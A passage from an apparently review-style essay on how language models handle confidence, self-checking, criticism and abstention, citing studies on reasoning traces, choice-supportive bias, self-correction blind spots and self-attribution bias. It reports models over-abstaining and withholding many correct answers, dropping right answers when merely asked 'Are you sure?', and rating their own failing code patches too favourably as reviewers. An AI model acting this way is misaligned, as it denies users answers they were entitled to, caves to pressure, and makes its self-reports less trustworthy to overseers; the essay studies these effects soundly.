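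This explains how a model can acquire backtracking, but not what triggers it. The direction might respond to an internal signal of error, or to features of the text after which human writers tend to reconsider. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether the direction is more active after wrong steps than after equally hard correct ones. The closest evidence gives little support to the idea of an error signal. In the grid task, Okcu and colleagues found that certain patterns of internal activity became more common when the preferred move changed, and the same patterns appeared whether the change was for the better or the worse.

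### Expected drift and surprise

Zhou and colleagues, also in November 2026, offered a more exact way to ask whether further reasoning helps. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that an answer forced at step $t$ is correct. (They call this the "commitment", a different use of the word from the one here.) Each change in it has two parts:

$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t = b_t+\eta_t$$

The drift, $b_t$, is the expected change given everything the model has written so far. The surprise, $\eta_t$, is the rest of the change, and it averages to zero. If $\Phi_t$ is the probability that the final answer will be correct, then $\Phi_t-\pi_t$ equals the total remaining drift.

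Suppose two reasoning traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If stopped now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 25%, so the first should stop and the second should continue. A probe that predicts only final correctness gives both the same score. It cannot detect when further reasoning lowers accuracy, because an accurate prediction of the final result already includes that loss.

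The equation has the same form as the drift-diffusion model. In that model, however, the drift acts on the evidence and on average always pushes it towards the true direction of the dots. An observer who weighs all the evidence correctly and picks the most probable answer cannot expect further evidence to make that answer worse. But a reasoning trace can have negative drift, and persistently negative drift would show that the reasoning model was not accumulating evidence properly.

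The data show little sign of this. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the right answer and had it continue reasoning four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. Some loss was inevitable because all the answers started out right, as it was in the human model when late evidence was useful. The net effect also depends on how many wrong answers further reasoning corrects.

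The net effect, measured by following the same traces over time, was positive. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, further reasoning raised the accuracy of the 1.5B model's unfinished traces by 8.5 points and that of a 7B model's by 20.0 points. Accuracy among unfinished traces still fell, because traces on easy problems finish early and the remaining ones are on harder problems. Graphs of accuracy against reasoning length can therefore seem to show models abandoning right answers when few do. Even a perfect stopping rule, with access to the right answers, would have added only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger.

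### What repeated checks are worth

The human model differs mainly in that its noise is fresh at every step. In a reasoning trace, each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, and the same parameters produce all of them, so an early mistake can affect every later check.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) models an extreme case, in which the first few tokens fix a hypothesis and every later step is biased towards text that agrees with it. Confidence then grows with the length of the trace while the chance of being right stays the same. The paper's data, from Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, are too weak to support this. It reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning length, but also that the expected calibration error fell to 0.015 at the longest. These figures can't both be right if they were measured on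 the same answers, because the error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

Experiments that supply a model with a chosen reasoning trace give better evidence that its answers depend on the trace. Okcu and colleagues paired the description of one grid position with part of the trace from another. The forced move matched the trace with a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the position shown with a probability of 0.13 to 0.17. Dalton replayed ten complete but wrong traces to models that got the sums right without reasoning. The model from the training stage that produced the traces repeated all ten wrong answers, and the model from the final stage repeated seven.

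Fresh attempts at a problem are not fully independent checks either. Scalena and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20b attempted the same mathematics problem several times, its sets of confident wrong guesses mostly overlapped. When Zhou and colleagues had a model attempt 367 problems repeatedly, ten problems accounted for 40% of the cases in which it lost a right answer.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a model makes $n$ equally noisy checks, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. If one check has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of all $n$ has variance $\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]/n$. The average of $m$ independent checks would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checks that the $n$ correlated ones are worth:

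$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation between checks | Worth of 10 checks | Worth of 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of such checks can provide more than two would. Suppose each check alone would justify 60% confidence in an answer, and all ten agree equally strongly. Ten independent checks would together justify 98% confidence, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed noise would justify only 68%. If a model's confidence rises with each "let me verify" as though the check were independent, the model will become badly overconfident even if no individual check is biased. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured the correlation, which probably varies with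 the task and the kind of check.

The formula applies to steps that estimate the same thing again, but a calculation can produce a result the model did not have before. In the logic puzzles that Han and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it answered directly, but got 51% right after writing out its reasoning. In Dalton's addition problems, the carried digits were results of this kind. When Dalton stopped the fully trained model from attending to the steps that computed and used a carry, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. It fell only to 78.6% when the blocked steps were a random pair. Such steps add no new facts about the question, but they make usable what was only implicit in it. Checking a sum by a different method can help for the same reason, as long as the two methods tend to fail in different places.

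A tool can bring in information from outside the model. A calculator's errors do not depend on which answer the model favours, and a search can return a fact that the model's parameters lack. In the human model, this is like showing a second burst of dots after the choice. The tool is only partly independent, though, because the model writes the input and interprets the result. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B's search query stayed essentially the same throughout the trace on more than half of the questions. If an early assumption shapes the query, the search may return evidence that bears only on that assumption.

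## How language models treat their own answers and outside criticism

Besides tools, a model can get outside information from a person or a second model that disagrees with its answer. Chatbots sometimes respond to disagreement by defending a mistake, and sometimes by dropping a right answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether both reactions come from biases that can be measured separately. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 under the title *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

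### An experiment in two turns

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 12B. The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and was correct about 76% of the time. A second prompt repeated the question and added the answer and accuracy of an adviser, another language model. Gemma then gave its final answer.

The researchers made up the adviser, including its answers and accuracy, so they could vary three things independently. They either left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". The adviser agreed, disagreed or had its answer replaced with "xx". Its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

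Nobody could run the hidden condition on people, who remember what they have just chosen. A model has no record of its earlier answer except the text in its input. The hidden condition therefore shows how it handles the same question and the same advice when it has no earlier answer to defend. (A different final answer in this condition is a change of mind only from the experimenter's point of view.)

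The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities of the letters "a" and "b" after the words "My answer is:". These raw probabilities were too extreme, so they divided the log-odds by 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on other questions. For instance, raw log-odds of 4 mean a 98% chance of writing "b", but dividing them by 3.3 gives a confidence of 77%. In the second turn, the researchers measured confidence in the first answer again, whether or not Gemma kept that answer.

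### The effect of seeing the first answer

According to the July 2025 preprint, Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and on 13.1% when it was visible. The table breaks this down by type of advice. The last two columns compare Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer who starts with the same confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. Positive values mean overconfidence.

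| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

(The 12% follows from the other figures.) The first row is the cleanest comparison because Gemma received no advice. Rewording and random sampling alone changed about one answer in eight when Gemma's answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was too high by 0.21.

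Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it. The visible answer gives Gemma no new information about the city, since the question is still in the prompt and the same parameters produced the answer. At most, Gemma could be counting its evidence twice. With two options, that would raise confidence by at most about 15 percentage points, for example from 75% to 90%, but the actual rise was larger.

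The way the researchers measured confidence may explain part of this. They defined confidence as the rescaled probability that Gemma writes a particular letter, so anything that makes Gemma more likely to repeat a letter counts as higher confidence. With this measure, the researchers could not detect a case in which a model keeps an answer while doubting it.

### The effect of criticism

Suppose Gemma has a confidence of 0.80 in its first answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. If the first answer is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of disagreeing. If it is wrong, the adviser had a 70% chance. Bayes' rule gives

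$$\frac{0.80\times0.30}{0.80\times0.30+0.20\times0.70}=0.63$$

Under Bayes' rule, Gemma's confidence should fall by 0.17, and Gemma should keep its answer. But Kumaran and colleagues found that when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as it should, on average. A fall that large would leave Gemma's confidence at 0.37, so it would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should.

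When the first answer was visible, opposing advice also had 2.0 times the influence it should have had. In the example, this would lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.46, but the average boost of 0.21 from seeing the answer would raise it back to 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. Because the two errors can nearly cancel, a model can be well calibrated after criticism without having weighed the criticism properly. The larger Gemma 3 27B had a confidence error of only 0.007 in this condition, although it overweighted opposing advice even more than the 12B model did.

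The reversals show the oversensitivity more directly. With two options, a Bayesian observer should switch only if its confidence in its first answer is lower than the opposing adviser's accuracy. In a larger run, with 10,000 questions per condition and the first answer hidden, the researchers estimated the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule favours switching below | Gemma mostly switched below |
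|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma was told in the prompt that the adviser was right 50% of the time, which on a two-choice question is no better than guessing, so the adviser's opinion should have had no effect. Yet Gemma mostly adopted that opinion when its own confidence was below 0.77. Random sampling cannot explain this, because at that confidence Gemma would repeat its answer about 98% of the time if it sampled again from the original probabilities. But Gemma switched more often when the adviser's accuracy was higher and less often when its own confidence was higher, so it was not simply following the adviser.

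The evidence that agreeing advice gets roughly the right weight is weaker, because confidence cannot rise above 1. From a starting confidence of 0.80, agreement from a 70% adviser could move Gemma at most 1.9 times as far as it should, compared with 4.8 times for disagreement. With a 90% adviser, the limit for agreement is only 1.2 times. Log-odds have no such ceiling, and converting the shifts in the example to log-odds gives a weight of 2.3 for opposing advice and 1.1 for agreeing advice, so a substantial gap remains.

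Talluri and colleagues found the opposite in people, who give less weight to evidence against a choice they have made. Gemma resembles people in that it tends to keep an answer it can see, but it differs from them in giving too much weight to disagreement. The comparison is also rather loose, because the human participants saw more dots or numbers, while Gemma received a claim from a supposed adviser.

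Other models gave similar results. DeepSeek 7B ignored the advice, so the researchers could not analyse it in the same way, and OpenAI's interface did not give them the probabilities for o1-preview.

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the answer is visible | Changed after opposing advice, hidden / visible | Overweighting of opposing / agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% / 39.2% | 2.58 / 1.10 |
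| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% / 39.2% | 3.40 / 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% / 83.8% | 2.44 / 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% / 36.2% | not measured |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. When it was shown its own answer, its rate of spontaneous changes fell from 35.2% to 0.7%, but it was still almost as likely to change its answer when an adviser disagreed. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the numbers may differ for current ones.

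A challenge can also contain no advice, as in the common question *Are you sure?* *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) tested this question on models that had recommended a price. After this single question, Claude often switched to a price the user had suggested, even an implausible one, whereas ChatGPT revised more cautiously.

A small drop in confidence would be reasonable, since people may ask the question more often when something looks wrong. Suppose they ask it after 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The question then doubles the odds of an error, so a confidence of 80% should fall to 67%, which is still no reason to switch answers. Oversensitivity to being questioned may also be part of why GPT-4 became less accurate when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its answers, because a request for a review can read as a hint that something is wrong.

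### Copying, context or ownership

Gemma might stick to a visible answer because it copies the letter without using the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, which Gemma always answered correctly. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma's second answer differed from the one shown 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer, so it must have been using the question.

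This rules out blind copying but not a weaker tendency to repeat an answer. Telling odd from even is so easy that Gemma can answer from the question itself and disregard the visible letter. The letter may well have more influence on a latitude question, where Gemma is less sure. Even on the easy task, Gemma kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged over the types of advice.

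A second possibility is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts stored in their parameters. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence, like the earlier answer, was in the prompt. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was shown (17.2% of the time, against 33.2% when it was hidden), and the effect was about as large as before.

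In the third test, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, which is not a reliable difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own.

This control is flawed because the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gives little reason to stick with that model's answer. The prompt also mentioned two other models, which may have weakened the first answer's influence. A better control would describe the other model as exactly as accurate as Gemma.

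*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) approached ownership differently, by presenting the same answer either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message and then asking how confident the model was in it. The study tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice exam questions. The models expressed confidence in three ways: through the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and with a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

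On average, confidence was higher by 0.16, 0.18 and 0.27 on the three measures when the answer was presented as the model's own. The difference varied a lot between models; for percentages, it was 0.35 for Qwen3 30B but under 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences from 0.08 to 0.22. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options.

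On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so three of the four were wrong, and many were answers the model would not have given. An answer's place in the conversation is therefore enough to produce the effect, even if the model did not write it. People similarly defend choices they only believe they made. For two of the three measures, the model also reported its confidence in words or numbers, so the ownership effect is not just a tendency to repeat a letter.

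The result is also evidence against the models having a general tendency to please the user, because that would have made them more confident in the user's answers. A model can apparently be too confident in its own answer until someone objects, and then give it up too easily.

### Ownership and what the model has just written

Any text in a model's input can influence what it writes next, whoever wrote it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this influence from the effect of the model having written the text itself, using a method from research on cognitive dissonance. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him as a leader. The researchers prompted it to ignore the essay and rely on its general knowledge for the rating.

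The model's ratings moved strongly towards whichever side it had argued. In some of the second study's 900 runs, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In other runs, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. Ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write them, and by 4.2 when it was given an apparent choice. Differences in essay quality, as scored by Claude 3.5, did not explain the increase.

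Most of the shift therefore appeared even when the model had no choice, and Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's presence in the input could explain that part. They attribute the rest to something like a human sense of self. That seems too strong, because the "free" prompt added both a choice and an explanation of what the researchers wanted and why.

The evidence for a sense of self is therefore weak. A cleaner test would use the same instructions and the same essay each time, and vary only whether the essay appears in GPT-4o's own turn or in the user's message.

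### Errors in the model's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models also correct their own errors less often than other people's. He inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, let the model continue, and checked whether it reached the right answer. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. He defined the self-correction blind spot as

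$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

If a model corrects 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is about 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The models could correct many of these errors in a user's message, so they had the necessary knowledge.

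However, the two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as who wrote it. An error in the user's message comes before a new turn, in which the model is expected to respond to what it has read, while an error in the model's own reply comes mid-turn, when the model may simply carry on or stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate these two differences, and he attributes the effect to conversational role, not authorship.

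The 64.5% figure also doesn't estimate how many of their own mistakes models could catch. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most inserted errors are unlike the model's own, which tend to result from what it knows or doesn't know.

Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tsui concludes that the ability to correct was present but inactive.

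Adding "Wait" might work by prompting the model to actually check its answer, or by signalling that a correction should follow. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that treated "Wait" as proof of a mistake would not lose points for it. Adding the word to right answers as well would show how many of them the model changes to wrong ones.

Tsui also examined the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He took the average state at the end of an error in the model's reply and subtracted the average state at the end of the same error in the user's message. Steering against the resulting direction generally increased self-correction, while steering with a random direction of the same size mostly did not. "Wait" barely moved the state along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

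### Ratings of the model's own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that even when a model is explicitly asked to look for errors in its own work, its review is affected by where that work appears in the conversation. In the study, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. A patch counted as working if it passed the software's own tests.

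GPT-5's ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. The AUROC was 0.92 when GPT-5 rated a patch it had written in an earlier turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The separation got worse because the ratings of failing patches rose most.

The 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model that had just made the mistakes, so the exact size of the gap deserves some caution. Still, the comparison uses the same patches and directly measures the ability to find errors. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in its own turn. For code, the bias seems to occur only when the model actually wrote the work, whereas a single inserted letter was enough in the exam questions. This may be because a patch contains far more cues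 to its author than a letter does.

### When wording and position disagree

A prompt can attribute an answer explicitly, by stating who wrote it, or implicitly, by putting it in the model's turn or the user's. Khullar and colleagues found that explicit statements had little effect. When a patch was in the user's message, saying that the model itself or another model had written it typically changed average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. In the latitude experiment, however, a sentence attributing the answer to another model removed the bias.

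These results need not conflict, because the sentences did different jobs:

| Position of the answer | Prompt presents it as the model's own, or does not say | Prompt says another model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | Bias in all four studies | No bias in the latitude experiment |
| User's message | Little or no bias for code | Little or no bias for code |

Khullar and colleagues tried to make a model treat text in the user's message as its own, but simply telling it that the text was its own did not work. Kumaran and colleagues tried the reverse, apparently leaving the answer in the model's turn and telling the model to disown it. Perhaps a model favours an answer only if the answer is in its own turn and nothing in the prompt contradicts its authorship. However, the table combines different tasks and models, and the one result in the top right is subject to the problem of unknown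 accuracy. An experiment that crossed position and wording on the same questions would settle this.

The exam-question experiment does not separate them either, because the wording changed along with the position. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, they wrote "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

### The role of training

Models learn to take turns in a conversation during the training that makes a base model into a chatbot, so this training is an obvious place to look for the cause. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in public training data. The typical example in ordinary conversational datasets contained none, while the typical examples in two large sets of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so a chatbot's training data includes few examples of an assistant correcting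 itself in mid-reply.

Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. This is good evidence that training data can produce or remove the blind spot. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits this explanation. But they can still be biased towards their own answers, since the reasoning model o1-preview changed its answer much less often when it could see its first one.

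The evidence on confidence is less direct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that conversational training raised the expected calibration error by about 13 percentage points, and that using the chat format added almost 3 more. This shows that the training harms calibration, but not that it creates the ownership effect.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models overreact to criticism because training on human feedback teaches them to defer to others, but they did not test this. Deference alone would also lead models to give too much weight to advice that agrees with them, and it cannot explain why models are more confident when they can see their own earlier answer. Researchers could test the suggestion directly by running the two-turn experiment on the same model before and after this training.

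### Chosen options and preferred work

Choice-supportive bias also affects how people remember and describe the options. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for this in language models acting as evaluators. They tested whether a model attributes good features to the option it chose and bad ones to the option it rejected, and whether it rates the same feature more favourably in a chosen option.

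In a follow-up paper, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias with 2,500 training examples. Some examples required the model to answer from the stated facts, and others presented the same features once in a chosen option and once in a rejected one. The bias fell by more than 80% on the memory test and by about 94% on the rating test. The training examples closely resemble the tests, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

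Changing the prompt worked less reliably. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o-mini's tendency to credit its chosen option with good features from 0.32 to 0.16, but raised Qwen3-235B's from 0.07 to 0.28. More reasoning can evidently give a model more opportunity to justify its choice.

Models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output, according to earlier studies that Khullar and colleagues review. One study traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find more predictable, as their own usually is. This need not be an ownership effect, since a model might favour predictable text even with no indication of who wrote it. To distinguish familiarity from ownership, a study must keep the work the same and change only the attribution.

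### What the remedies change

The simplest remedies move an answer out of the model's turn before asking the model to evaluate it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting exam answers as the user's reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they measured confidence. But three quarters of those answers were wrong and the models were overconfident, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved calibration. The models' confidence in the four options, which should add up to 100%, still totaled between 135% and 243%. There is better evidence that the fresh context in the code experiment helps find errors, because it improved the AUROC.

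Hiding Gemma's first answer from it removed its excess confidence when there was no advice. But that excess had been offsetting its overreaction to disagreement, so hiding the answer made its confidence less accurate when advice opposed it. With opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B was underconfident by 0.30 when its answer was hidden and overconfident by 0.09 when it was visible. Someone who wants a second opinion on a model's answer might do better to first collect the model's own evaluation in a fresh context, then combine it with the adviser's view outside the model using Bayes' rule. This requires reasonably accurate figures for both, which are often hard to get.

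A fresh context also doesn't correct the model's false beliefs. In Tsui's experiment, models corrected at most 10.8% of natural errors, which suggests that this is a serious limit for facts and mathematics. GPT-5's high AUROC on its own patches suggests that the limit may be less serious for code, where a reviewer can compare the patch with the problem it is supposed to solve.

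## What a model's stated confidence tells us

Combining a model's stated confidence with an adviser's opinion makes sense only if that confidence estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. It may instead reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The two are usually correlated, so researchers need a task in which they can differ, and they have borrowed one from work on rats.

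In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008), rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. A nearly even mixture made the choice hard. In one version the reward came after a delay, so a rat could keep waiting or give up and start a new trial. Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice was probably right, and the rats waited longer when the evidence for their choice was better. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that waiting time reflects confidence much better than reaction time does. When researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, at the base of the frontal lobes, waiting times reflected confidence less well, but the choices were just as accurate.

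A signal can predict behaviour without being a confidence signal. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, also require that it come from a statistical computation. To support metacognition, it must inform several kinds of behaviour as well. This is hard to check in rats, because their waiting time is both the measure of confidence and the behaviour that confidence should guide. With a language model, researchers can measure confidence first and then measure the behaviour separately.

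### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes an experiment in four phases. In the first, GPT-4o and three other models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and asked the model to state its confidence in a separate prompt. In the second, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

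GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its answer probability from the first phase predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. When that probability was 77%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time.

The third phase tested causation by steering Gemma 3 27B. The researchers derived a direction from questions the model answered correctly, by comparing its internal states when the answer was far more probable than the abstain option with its states when the lead was small. Adding this direction cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model answered more. The extra answers were therefore less accurate than average, as expected if steering mainly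 made the model answer questions it was less sure of.

A mediation analysis then estimated how much of this effect was due to changes in confidence. The method multiplies the effect of steering on confidence by the effect of confidence on abstention. One unit of steering raised the confidence measure by 0.11, and one unit of confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product, calculated from unrounded values, is −0.55, which is 67% of the total effect of −0.82. Another 26% was due to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

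The 67% is less informative than it looks because the supposed cause, the shift in confidence, is almost the same thing as the decision to abstain. The shift is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. Gemma always output the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was ahead. The steering direction has a similar weakness, because it came from the same margin between the best answer and the abstain option and may partly represent a tendency to output "5". The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's internal state controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents a belief about being right.

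The fourth phase avoids this problem because it uses confidence measured in the first phase, before the models could abstain. The researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, and varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less when its earlier confidence was higher, but it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although under the instruction it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the top threshold.

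Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. This was surprising because verbal confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' behaviour seemed to depend on something in verbal confidence that had little to do with whether their answers were right.

### Commitment and correctness

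Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this directly. A model answered a question and, in a separate prompt, rated its confidence in the answer. In another prompt it saw the question and its answer again and chose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. Nothing in the first two prompts mentioned this later decision. Kumaran then compared how well the same confidence ratings predicted two things:

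$$\text{gap}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of what the model will do than of whether it is right. The table gives the AUROCs for four models answering four-option factual questions without reasoning.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness / abstention | Answer probability: correctness / abstention |
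|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.67 |

Stated confidence had a positive gap in every row. Answer probability predicted correctness better and had no consistent gap, although it too favoured abstention in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. When a set of harder, ten-option questions was added, the median gap was 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.02 for answer probability. The pattern also held under a neutral prompt that left out the warning to be careful. That change cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions from 72% to 35%.

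Gemma 4's confidence ratings predicted its abstentions well, but it abstained almost as often on its right answers (14.1%) as on its wrong ones (16.9%). Abstaining therefore raised its accuracy on the answers it gave only from 57.8% to 58.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose more, from 63.7% to about 80%, but it withheld 65.1% of its right answers along with 84.6% of its wrong ones.

Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, gave similar results on four sets of questions. Stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But answer probability was no longer clearly the better guide to correctness, as stated confidence was better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both. The model has usually settled on an answer by the end of a reasoning trace, so the probability of the final token is a poor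 measure of doubts earlier in the trace.

Kumaran also tested whether the model's internal state at the post-answer token, where earlier work had found a stored evaluation, could predict its later decision to abstain. In Gemma 4, a probe at this token predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the signals are unrelated, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

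### How an honest signal could produce the gap

A positive gap does not by itself show that stated confidence reflects anything other than correctness. Suppose a model gives 400 answers, 100 each at confidences of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and is perfectly calibrated. It gets 240 right, and its confidence separates these from the 160 wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.24, as large as most of those Kumaran found, even though the model's confidence reflects only how likely each answer is to be correct.

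The gap arises because the model's decision depends directly on its confidence, whereas even an answer with 90% confidence is sometimes wrong. The gap shrinks if the model follows its confidence threshold less strictly. If it abstains on 80% of the answers below the threshold and 20% of those above, the AUROC for abstention falls to 0.80 and the gap to 0.04.

Kumaran tried to solve this problem by removing from stated confidence whatever it shares with answer probability. The method fits a straight line that predicts each rating from the answer probability, then keeps only the residual, the amount by which the rating lies above or below the line. Kumaran argued that if stated confidence were just a noisy reading of the evidence for the answer, the residual would be noise and predict nothing. If stated confidence also reflected a readiness to commit, the residual would predict abstention but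 not correctness.

The second prediction fitted the data. Across the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set, the residual predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Removing stated confidence from answer probability instead left a signal that predicted both, with an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The effect varied a lot in strength, though. On the factual questions, Gemma 4's residual kept 90% of its power to predict abstention and GPT-4o's kept 17%.

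The test has its own gap, because noise in the confidence signal can predict abstention if the model acts on the noisy signal. Suppose stated confidence is the true evidence plus an equally large random error, and the model abstains on the half of its answers with the lowest stated confidence. Removing the evidence leaves only the error, which is unrelated to correctness. The error still predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83, because it helped determine which answers fell into the lower half. Kumaran attributes this same pattern to a readiness to commit.

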